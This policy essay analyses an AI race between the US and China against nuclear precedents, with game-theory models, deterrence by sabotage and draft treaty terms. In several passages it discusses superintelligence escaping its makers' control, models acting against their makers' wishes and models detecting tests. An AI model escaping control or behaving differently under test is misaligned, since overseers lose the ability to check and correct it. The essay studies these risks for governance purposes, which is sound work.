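| Uses | A weapon | Almost any mental work | Weakens the case for a treaty |
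| Secrecy | Nearly total | Products on public sale, with some stronger models kept back | Weakens the case for racing on fear alone |
| Agreement about the danger | Nobody could deny it after Hiroshima | Experts and governments disagree | Weakens the case for a treaty, for now |
| Control of the product | A bomb has no aims | A model may act against its makers' wishes | Weakens the case for racing and strengthens the case for a treaty |

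The biggest weakness of the analogy is that the AI race has no finish line. In their AI Frontiers article *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even one crude bomb changes its position in the world. They argue that the strategic value of AI, by contrast, grows by degrees. If they are right, being six months behind in AI is a handicap, like having slower computers, and does not justify accepting a serious risk of catastrophe.

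Supporters of racing can answer that AI progress may not stay gradual. If models become good enough to improve their own successors, progress could speed up until a lead of a few months becomes decisive. Rendall and colleagues take this possibility seriously and think its early stages may already be visible, since AI now does crucial engineering work on new AI. But they also report that new ideas still have to pass through factories and procurement offices, and that spies might quickly wipe out any lead.

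Even a large lead in AI might not defeat a country with nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear forces even from attacks planned with a superintelligence's help. The case for racing despite almost any risk depends heavily on Fearon being wrong and on AI improving itself quickly. In the same paper, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns that unrestrained competition risks disaster, while Sarah Kreps, who studies technology and war, thinks faster development could make relations between the powers more stable.

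Gradual progress is also a problem for a treaty that needs an agreed trigger. Martin and Halina note that experts disagree about how to recognise even human-level AI, so a government could dispute a test result it disliked.

Chips give a treaty something physical to control. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's compute in 2024, so an agreement between the two would cover most of it. Inspectors would find chips harder to detect than uranium, because chips give off no radiation. A more basic problem is that chips matter most during training. Once a model is trained, a thief or a careless employee can send it across the world as a file, and its developer cannot get it back.

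Copying also weakens the case for racing. Even with stolen designs, the Soviet Union spent years building its bomb, but a country that stole a finished AI model would need only enough chips to run it. If a country spent heavily and took great risks to be first, its rival might still have the same model soon afterwards. The winner could keep an advantage by having many more chips, which is a reason to value a lead in compute more than a lead in models.

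Because AI is useful for almost everything, a country that gave it up would lose far more than one that gave up a weapon. Klyman and Piliero note that the same AI system might help one chemist to find a medicine and another to make a nerve agent. Few countries would sign a treaty that banned the whole technology. A treaty that covered only the most capable models would have to draw a line within a single technology. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants drew such a line between safe and dangerous nuclear work, and that was already difficult.

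Private ownership of AI complicates the politics of a treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of specialists, contrasts the state-controlled origins of nuclear weapons with the private sector's role in AI. Truman could have ordered the Manhattan Project to stop, but a president who wanted to stop the AI companies would need a law or an emergency power, and would face opposition from their lawyers and shareholders. Still, governments often regulate private companies, and only a few companies are at the frontier of AI. The money they have at stake is probably a greater obstacle than their private ownership.

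AI development is more open than the wartime bomb projects were, which weakens the case for racing, at least as it was made during the war. American officials can follow Chinese models, research papers and data centres far more closely than their predecessors followed Heisenberg's work, so they have less excuse for racing against an imagined rival. But openness also makes it harder to stop dangerous AI from spreading, since many models only one generation behind the best are free to download.

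Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas after August 1945 they agreed that the bomb was dangerous. Many leading AI experts signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but AI has not yet caused deaths on the scale of Hiroshima. That makes it harder to persuade a government to give something up. Still, RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* warns against the simple story that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. The timing supports this warning, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the bombing. A disaster might make governments take the danger of AI more seriously, but the 1940s give no assurance that it would lead to an agreement.

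The risk of losing control has hardly any parallel in the nuclear race. A country that won the race for the bomb could be sure of controlling it, but a superintelligence might escape the control of the government that built it. AI itself would then win the race, as Rendall and colleagues put it. This risk weakens the argument that a rival's victory is the worst outcome. It also gives rivals a shared interest in preventing loss of control, which Truman and Stalin did not have, because no government gains if another loses control of a superintelligence.

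The closest wartime parallel is the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists could largely settle that question with a calculation, but AI developers cannot do the same for their models. They can reward a model for behaving well, but they often do not know why it does so, and the most capable models can frequently detect tests.

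## When does racing defeat its own purpose?

A government that races to superintelligence wants to be safer than it would be if a rival got there first. Racing defeats this purpose when it adds more danger, through war or loss of control, than it removes by improving the chance of winning. Whether it does depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is and on what the rival would do if the government didn't race. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show roughly when the added danger exceeds the danger removed.

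### One example, three games

Suppose two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. A country gains 10 points if it wins the race and loses 5 if the other country wins. If there is a catastrophe, each country loses 100, whoever caused it. If both hold back, each gains 4, because AI still brings benefits but neither country dominates the other.

A country that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, which happens with probability q. On average it gets 10(1 − q) − 100q, or 10 − 110q, and the country that held back gets −5 − 95q. If both race, the probability of a catastrophe is p. Without a catastrophe, each country has an even chance of getting 10 or −5, which averages 2.5. Each country's overall average is therefore 2.5(1 − p) − 100p, or 2.5 − 102.5p. The table gives a country's average result for three pairs of values of p and q.

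| q and p | It races alone | Both hold back | Both race | It holds back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 5% | 7.80 | 4.00 | −2.63 | −6.90 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2% and 10% | 7.80 | 4.00 | −7.75 | −6.90 | Chicken |
| 10% and 15% | −1.00 | 4.00 | −12.88 | −14.50 | Stag hunt |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 7.8 points instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and −2.63 instead of −6.9 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get −2.63 each, although each would get 4 if both held back. A treaty has to remove the temptation to cheat, since a country gains 3.8 points by racing while its rival holds back. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to be more than 7.6 points to outweigh that gain.

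A treaty can also make restraint more rewarding. *The IAEA Solution*, a study of technology races, describes a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries without the bomb a similar bargain.

Chicken is named after the dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Racing alone still gives a country its best result, but if its rival is certain to race, it now does better by giving way (−6.9) than by racing too (−7.75). Each country therefore has a reason to commit itself early and publicly, for example by announcing a national crash programme, hoping the other will back down. If both do so, they get the worst result in the game. A treaty needs penalties here too, but a threat to resume the race would not be believable, because carrying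 it out would hurt the country that made it. Sanctions or a loss of access to chips would work better. The treaty also has to be agreed before either side commits itself.

The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, though each is tempted to chase a passing hare. A country whose rival holds back now prefers to hold back too, because it gets 4 by doing so and −1 by racing alone. It would race only out of fear that its rival is racing, so a treaty mainly has to reassure each side that the other is keeping to it. With these figures, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is at least about one in four.

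Some heads of AI companies describe their own situation similarly. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

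The numbers in the example are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real risks. The kind of game depends on the order of the four results, not their exact size, but small changes in the numbers can alter that order. With these payoffs, racing against a restrained rival is the better choice as long as q is below about 5.5 per cent. If a catastrophe meant losing 1,000 points instead of 100, the limit would be about 0.6 per cent. Two people can therefore agree about the risk and still disagree about racing, because one thinks extinction is far worse than defeat and the other thinks it is only somewhat worse.

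Governments also act on what they believe the risks are. Suppose one government believes the figures for the prisoner's dilemma and the other believes those for the stag hunt. The first will race whatever the other does. The second, knowing this, does better by racing too, even though it thinks the race is a disaster. One government that thinks the risk is low is enough to start a race, so it may be worth convincing a rival of the danger even when there is no prospect of a treaty.

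The example treats the two countries as equals, which the United States and China are not. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard, and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Both race if they are nearly level and do not fear catastrophe enough, and both pause without an agreement if they fear it very much. In between, they may face a stag hunt, in which each will pause only if it expects the other to, or the leader may pause while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. In that last case, a treaty would have to offer the laggard more than the leader.

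Roussel and colleagues also find that a pause is more feasible if the winner's advantage is smaller, or if nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but they concede that the conditions for a moratorium currently look limited.

### More teams and more knowledge

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is set by chance between 0 and a maximum, µ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

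A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is at its maximum of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose there are n teams, and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level, s, by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s times e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, the equilibrium is full safety. Adding teams therefore tends to lower safety.

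Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose enmity is at its maximum and µ is 2, so that differences in skill can count for up to twice as much as dropping all safety precautions. For two teams, the formulas give no risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if everyone knows every team's capability. For five teams, the figures are 60, 67 and 67 per cent.

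A leader who sees a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. With public knowledge and maximum enmity, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. A leader ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe.

Both results have exceptions. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. If skill and enmity both matter little, the race can be safer when every team's capability is public than when each team knows only its own.

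The model's risk estimates are high partly because it assumes that each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster that harms everyone. Few governments would openly say this. Halving this enmity lowers the risk for two fully informed teams from 42 to 23 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

Not knowing a rival's progress can also be dangerous. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) notes that a developer who overestimates a rival may put too much effort into capability and too little into safety, and gives the wartime bomb project as an example. A developer who learns that it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. Better intelligence might therefore do less to calm a close race with China than it could have done for the race against Germany.

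The teams in *Racing to the precipice* also choose their safety level once and cannot respond to one another afterwards. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a newer model in which two companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and the risk of disaster grows as the leading company gets further ahead of that research. Both companies race if the risk is low, and both keep to a safer pace without any agreement if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can persist, and which one occurs depends largely on what each company expects the other to do.

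Here secrecy makes restraint harder. A company that can hide its best models until release can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so cheating is more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies that care only about profit, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

*Racing to Ruin* models companies that cannot start again once they stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing until disaster can become self-sustaining if companies learn too slowly that a rival has stopped. But when the companies trust each other only moderately, faster news can give each a reason to wait for the other to stop first. Taken together, the models suggest that openness helps most when each side can respond to what it sees and has some trust that the other will stop too. If neither side will slow down, openness can make both less careful.

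### When safety research increases the danger

Safety research can also have a perverse effect. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to use a new technology first. Their knowledge grows by chance over time. In each round, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the competition but also more likely to cause a disaster, which both states consider worse than losing. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without risk, so both have a reason to wait.

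The trade-off between power and safety is familiar from nuclear history. President Eisenhower secretly allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. This improved their chances of stopping an invasion, but he knew it also raised the risk of accidental nuclear war.

If researchers make the most powerful version somewhat safer, a state that had been holding back may decide to use it. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states are cautious when each use of the powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Below about 17 per cent, both use it whether they are ahead, behind or level. Cutting the risk per use from just above 20 per cent to just below 17 per cent therefore raises the chance that the race ends in disaster.

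Stafford and colleagues do not conclude that safety research is a mistake, because any improvement in safety helps once states are already using their most powerful technology. Rendall and colleagues mention a Cold War case that fits this, in which the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries had already deployed thousands of weapons, so there was little danger that safer ones would tempt them to start deploying them. For AI that nobody has dared to deploy, a modest safety advance might do more harm than a large one.

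Stafford and colleagues find that a race can become more or less dangerous when the laggard catches up. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to win by cutting corners on safety, the laggard waits, and the danger grows if it catches up, as people often assume. But a very hostile laggard with fairly capable technology may gamble because it expects to lose otherwise, and it becomes more careful if it draws level. In this model, American chip restrictions make a gamble less likely if they leave China far behind, but could provoke one if they leave it hostile, capable and slightly behind.

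These models leave out much, including elections, alliances, and companies that may not do what their governments want. They provide no way to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. They are most useful for showing which facts matter. Several of their surprising results come from assumptions that critics can examine.

### The case for racing

Supporters of racing worry most about holding back while the rival goes ahead. In the example, a country in that position loses only 6.9 to 14.5 points, which may be far too few. If Aschenbrenner is right about permanent dictatorship, a country that lost the race might never recover. Suppose the penalty for losing is 50 points instead of 5, with the same risks as in the stag hunt. Holding back together is still the best result for both countries, but each should now hold back only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will too, up from about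 25 per cent.

For this reason, many who favour racing want democracies to be ahead. Amodei argued in an October 2024 essay that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A lead might let the coalition deter attacks and offer other countries a share of AI's benefits if they accept its rules. Those who hold this view think that someone has to be ahead, and that a government that answers to voters and courts is less likely to abuse a lead than one that does not.

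The second worry is that the rival would cheat, as the Soviet Union did on the biological weapons treaty. If a breach can decide the outcome before anyone discovers it, punishing the cheat afterwards would be useless. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation, which objects that a one-sided pause would give China an enormous advantage. This is a good argument against pausing alone, but it does not rule out a verified agreement.

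Racing may even reduce the risk of catastrophe if the rival would go ahead anyway and is much less careful, because holding back would leave the most dangerous work to the least careful developer. But this is true only if the careful country stays careful under pressure and its racing doesn't make the rival hurry more.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a shorter transition to very advanced AI would leave governments less time to make dangerous mistakes about each other. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before the AI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. They may assume the worst and feel that they have to act before it is too late. She points to 1945 to 1962, when the American and Soviet governments knew little about each other's forces and had crises over Berlin,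 Korea and Cuba. Once the AI existed, governments could also use it to forecast how a rival would react to a blockade or a sanction, and so misread each other less.

Kreps assumes that development is fairly transparent, with published test results and visible amounts of computing. She admits that a government might gain by hiding its progress while others reveal theirs. This is the main problem with her argument, because the more decisive governments think a lead will be, the more they will want to keep it secret. In the late 1950s, Americans feared a Soviet missile lead, and that fear faded because intelligence improved, not because either country built missiles faster. Kreps therefore makes a better case for openness than for speed.

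In the same collection, Miles Brundage gives evidence that competition already leads developers to cut corners. Leading AI companies used to hold back some finished models for many months before release. By 2025, according to Kreps and colleagues, outside testers had between a few days and a few weeks to test a model. Better testing methods explain some of the change, but Brundage thinks competition does too. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said that the company might relax its safeguards if others did.

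### The Manhattan Trap

The most direct reply to the case for racing is that its own premises make racing extremely dangerous. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two of these premises. The first is that superintelligence would give the country that has it a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. The case for racing needs both premises, because a country has little reason to hurry unless it has a decisive advantage to gain and a rival to fear.

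If Washington believes these things, Beijing presumably does too. It would see an American project close to success as a threat to China's existence, and might attack the data centres or chip factories first. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid an attack. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing. The United States might keep its project secret, but the data centres would be enormous and visible. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

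Spying makes the problem worse. If China can steal the American models, the United States gains little lead from the money it spends. If China cannot steal them, it has a stronger reason to attack.

Even if the United States avoids a war, it has to control the system it has built. A system that can defeat a great power's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its makers if it escaped their control. It would also have to improve very quickly, because rivals could match slow progress or interfere with it. That speed leaves less time to test methods of control, and a race draws researchers and computing power away from that work.

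The last danger is a coup at home. If the United States does control its superintelligence, a few officials or company executives will control a system stronger than anything the rest of the country has. That would make a coup much easier, and the country might lose the liberal democracy it raced to protect. Congress, the courts and the public would have had little chance to prepare, since a race encourages speed and secrecy.

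Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma (their term for a stag hunt), not a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a country should hold back if there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will, so even imperfect checks could be enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall and colleagues' three authors, also rejects the prisoner's dilemma. It argues that supporters of racing overrate the prize and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

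### Testing the premises

The trap applies only to people who think that superintelligence would be decisive. James Fearon, whose argument about nuclear deterrence came up earlier, thinks it would not be. If he is right, China has less reason to start a war, but the United States also has less reason to race. Someone might still want a strong but not decisive lead in AI for its economic and military benefits. Katzke and Futerman accept that this is a different goal that need not involve a race to superintelligence. In practice the two goals may be hard to separate, because the same companies and data centres serve both.

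Governments may also be unsure whether superintelligence would be decisive, and this uncertainty could lead to a race without a war. If American officials thought there was a 20 per cent chance, they might race as a form of insurance. Chinese officials with the same belief might think it too uncertain to justify attacking a nuclear power.

There are other reasons to doubt that China would attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that superintelligence is still only theoretical, and that politicians are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine the United States and China going to war over something that looks harmless. Nobody attacked the Soviet bomb programme before 1949 either, although some Americans proposed it. But Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also note that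 much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where a conflict could start for other reasons.

Leaders' beliefs are what matter here. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a government might strike because it feared a rival was about to gain a decisive weapon, even if experts knew the weapon could not work.

Katzke and Futerman are right that very rapid progress would leave less time to learn how to control a system, and that a more powerful system would do more harm if it escaped. But they take no position on how likely loss of control is, and they say that any non-negligible risk of war, loss of control or political upheaval would make both countries prefer restraint. This follows only if the harm is extremely large. In the worked example, racing remains attractive at a 2 per cent risk if a catastrophe means a loss of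 100 points, but not if it means a loss of 1,000.

They also give an example that supports racing. In it, a government thinks building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, but that if it holds back there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, with results just as bad. If the government cares only about its own survival, it will build it. Restraint becomes the better choice only if it also makes China less likely to go ahead, which is why they put so much weight on an agreement.

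The danger of concentrated power is real, but it may not deter the leaders who decide whether to race. A president or party leader who expected to control the system might not see greater personal power as a drawback. The Chinese Communist Party has no liberal democracy to lose, though its leaders might fear that the system's operators would turn against them. American citizens therefore have much more reason than Beijing to oppose a race on these grounds.

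*The Manhattan Trap* is strongest against those who promise a decisive victory and also expect rivals to accept it quietly. It does not prove that every state would prefer a mutual halt, and it is too optimistic in suggesting that fear of conflict might be enough to enforce one. In 1946 the American and Soviet governments both had reason to fear a nuclear arms race, but they still could not agree on how to prevent it.

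### Deterrence by sabotage

Some writers would use the threat of attack to prevent a race. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a condition called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, with secret cyberattacks if possible and with open attacks on data centres if necessary. Every leading country would expect this, so none would try.

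In the worked example, MAIM lowers the payoff from racing alone. If a country whose project is sabotaged ends up with nothing, and q is 2 per cent, sabotage would have to succeed about half the time to make holding back the better choice. This estimate leaves out the harm from any war that followed.

MAIM has some advantages over a treaty. It does not require trust or a signature, and it builds on the spying and hacking that large countries already do. It also gives a government that fears falling behind an alternative to racing. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted governments to make MAIM more stable by agreeing which projects would provoke sabotage, and by keeping large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

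Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which would be obvious. Under MAIM, a country has to act before its rival's AI project succeeds, so it must guess how close the rival is. It could attack an ordinary research project by mistake or wait until the threat is useless. Without an agreed warning sign, two governments could easily disagree about whether a project had gone far enough to justify an attack.

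Sabotage might also fail. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a large AI programme, and physical attacks would mean striking a country with nuclear weapons. A government might keep racing because it doubts that its rival would take that risk. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, raises a further problem with secret sabotage. If the victim cannot tell who was responsible, it cannot credibly threaten to punish them, so third parties could attack and leave the two main rivals to blame each other.

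MAIM works only if each country's AI projects stay vulnerable to sabotage, but every country has a reason to protect its own. A government could justify this protection as ordinary security, because it also keeps out thieves and terrorists. The United States and the Soviet Union needed the ABM Treaty to keep their missile defences small. A stable form of MAIM might need a similar limit on how well data centres are protected, as well as an agreed line that no project may cross and a way to see which projects are approaching it.

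## What would an AI treaty have to contain, and could it be checked?

An AI treaty needs a limit that inspectors can measure. Most detailed proposals limit computing power, because chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. At the end of 2026, governments could probably find most very large AI data centres and trace most of the world's AI chips to their owners. They could not reliably find small sites, and they had no proven way to tell what a chip had been used for without sending people into the building. A treaty that limited only the largest projects would therefore be much easier to check than one that also covered smaller projects, but it would permit more dangerous AI.

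### The most detailed draft

In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI published the fullest draft treaty so far, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would halt work on superintelligence until that work can proceed safely, which the researchers think could take decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives their reason, which is that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join them.

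The draft's central clause limits the number of operations, or single steps of arithmetic, used in training. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in mid-2025, took about three times that many. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, developers would have to submit their code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

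Further training of models that already existed would have a separate limit of 10^23 operations. Governments cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, but they can try to stop anyone from greatly improving it. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they chose to limit computing because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

The table lists the main clauses and the precedents that Scher and colleagues cite. The draft measures computing power in H100s, which are AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022.

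| Subject | What the draft would require | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No runs above 10^24 operations; permission and monitoring above 10^22 | The 150-kiloton cap on underground tests in a 1974 American–Soviet treaty |
| Chip registration | Within 120 days, states register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared site | The exchange of data on missile sites under START I |
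| Chip production | Tracking from factory to data centre; a presumption against sales to countries outside the treaty; possible caps on output | Inspectors at a missile plant's gates under the INF Treaty; export rules in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) |
| Chip use | On-site inspectors, cameras, and power and network measurements; operators switch off chips that nobody can check | IAEA cameras and seals; missile test data shared under START I |
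| Research | No work that makes general AI much more capable or cheaper to train, or that helps people evade the checks | Secrecy rules in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 |
| Checks on research | Interviews, resident auditors and tracking of researchers' jobs | IAEA interviews; a 1990s scheme that employed former Soviet weapons scientists |
| Inspections | Access to a suspected site within 24 hours, at most 20 times a year in each country; asylum for whistleblowers | The Chemical Weapons Convention; the ABM Treaty's protection of spy satellites |
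| Penalties | Extra monitoring, loss of chips and sanctions, with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort | UN sanctions on Iran; the Stuxnet cyberattack; the 2025 air strikes on Iran |
| Withdrawal | Twelve months' notice, and removal or destruction of chip clusters | The Chemical Weapons Convention, with 90 days' notice and no such surrender |

Some of these precedents are weaker than they look. The 1974 treaty limited the tests of two countries that already had hydrogen bombs, whereas the AI limit is meant to keep everyone from acquiring something new. In all the cases of force, strong countries acted against weaker ones. Scher and colleagues found no arms control treaty that makes a departing country hand over its equipment. START I, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes as perhaps the closest existing agreement, let either side leave on six months'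 notice and keep its missiles.

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only members at first. A technical body under the council would keep the registers and coordinate inspections. Its director could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days unless the council agreed. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

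The council's voting rule is a serious weakness. A surprise inspection needs the consent of every member, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, gives the inspected country no right to refuse. However, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no country has ever used the procedure. Penalties also need consensus. If one of the two leading powers cheated, the other would have to rely on its own spies and respond alone, much as Henry Wallace had expected under the Baruch Plan.

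Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all of this at once. In their example of a staged start, the United States and China first make joint declarations, including a promise not to be the first to attack power grids or hospitals with AI. They then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most powerful systems and give notice of large training runs. Binding limits come later, after both countries have tested the checks on each other.

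Once the treaty was in force, inspectors would reach clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Reaching the smallest would take up to two years, which seems inconsistent with the draft's deadline of 120 days for registering every cluster.

Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up useful AI, end the American lead, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. It could also leak sensitive information and give governments powers that they might abuse. They accept that the political will does not exist. They think the treaty is worth these drawbacks even if the chance of extinction is only 10 per cent, and that less demanding versions would buy little time. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up within about six months if only the United States paused, and that others would catch up in perhaps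 two years if the United States and China paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere.

The draft does best on the first of the five tests of an agreement on a decisive technology, because its limit is a number. It deals with the fifth, what happens once the capability exists, by stopping development well short of superintelligence, so nobody has to recognise superintelligence when it appears. But governments would still have to decide when it was safe to resume, and the draft offers only possible conditions, such as a record of several years of researchers solving AI control problems.

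### Other designs

An earlier version of the draft was closer to what people usually mean by an "IAEA for AI". Its *Article III* would have created an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all the parties, an executive council and a technical secretariat. In the November version, the United States and China do most of the checking themselves. That suits two rivals who would not trust an international inspector's findings about each other, but it gives smaller countries less say and less independent information.

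Other proposals would put the most dangerous work into one joint international project. This design is the closest to the Acheson–Lilienthal plan and would make violations obvious in the same way. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, proposes halting development above a fixed amount of compute and discusses an international organisation to oversee the halt.

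A joint project would still be building the dangerous technology. It would also teach scientists from rival countries how to build it, and whoever controlled the site might seize the results. A joint project could follow a halt, however. Scher and colleagues list a jointly monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions they propose.

A coalition campaigning for a "Baruch Plan for AI" wants a powerful global body, with a charter that governments would write by vote so that no single country could block it. That would prevent a veto, but the veto was probably not why the original plan failed in 1946, and a majority vote would not bind a superpower that did not take part.

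Nicholas Emery-Xu and co-authors instead model their proposal on the non-proliferation bargain. A few leading states would keep the most advanced AI and accept rules on how they use it, and other states would receive a share of the benefits in return for not building their own. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", is a similar plan for the United States and its allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and use their hold on the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting them.

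Such a bargain is easier to start than a halt because the leaders give up less, but it does less to keep them from losing control of what they build. Atoms for Peace is a mixed precedent, since India made its first nuclear explosive with help meant for peaceful purposes. Sharing access to AI over the internet would be safer than sharing reactors was, because the supplier can cut off access.

The newest rival proposal is "Plan A", a detailed scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, as summarised in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause AI development in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts, and resume it in 2040. Each country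 regulates its own companies while the other checks compliance. According to Semafor, supporters of rapid AI development have already attacked the premise that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

Plan A would allow far more capable AI than MIRI's draft before stopping, so people would gain more from AI in the meantime. But by 2035 the models could do AI research. Inspectors would then have the much harder job of checking what existing models were working on, as well as whether anyone was training new ones.

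### What nuclear inspections can teach

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the record of agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow, and test bans. In each category, the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure. The serious violations that went undetected, such as Iraq's secret programme, happened under weaker systems. Baker adds that neither superpower is widely thought to have tried the worst possible violation, building far more long-range weapons than a treaty allowed. The strong systems may have no known major failures because they deterred cheating, or because nobody tested them properly.

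Baker concludes that, with two preparations, checking large-scale AI training could be about as hard as nuclear verification, which governments managed. Governments would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. They would also need to start early with an incomplete inspection system whose powers they could expand quickly when they wanted to, since every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one.

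However, the nuclear timetable would be too slow for AI. The IAEA's Additional Protocol came six years after the discovery of Iraq's programme, and many countries took far longer to adopt it. Six years is longer than the time between the first ChatGPT and the models of 2026.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, and that no comparable method can show in advance that an AI system will do harm. Inspectors may one day be able to prove that a developer used fewer than 10^24 operations to train a model, but that would not prove that the model was safe.

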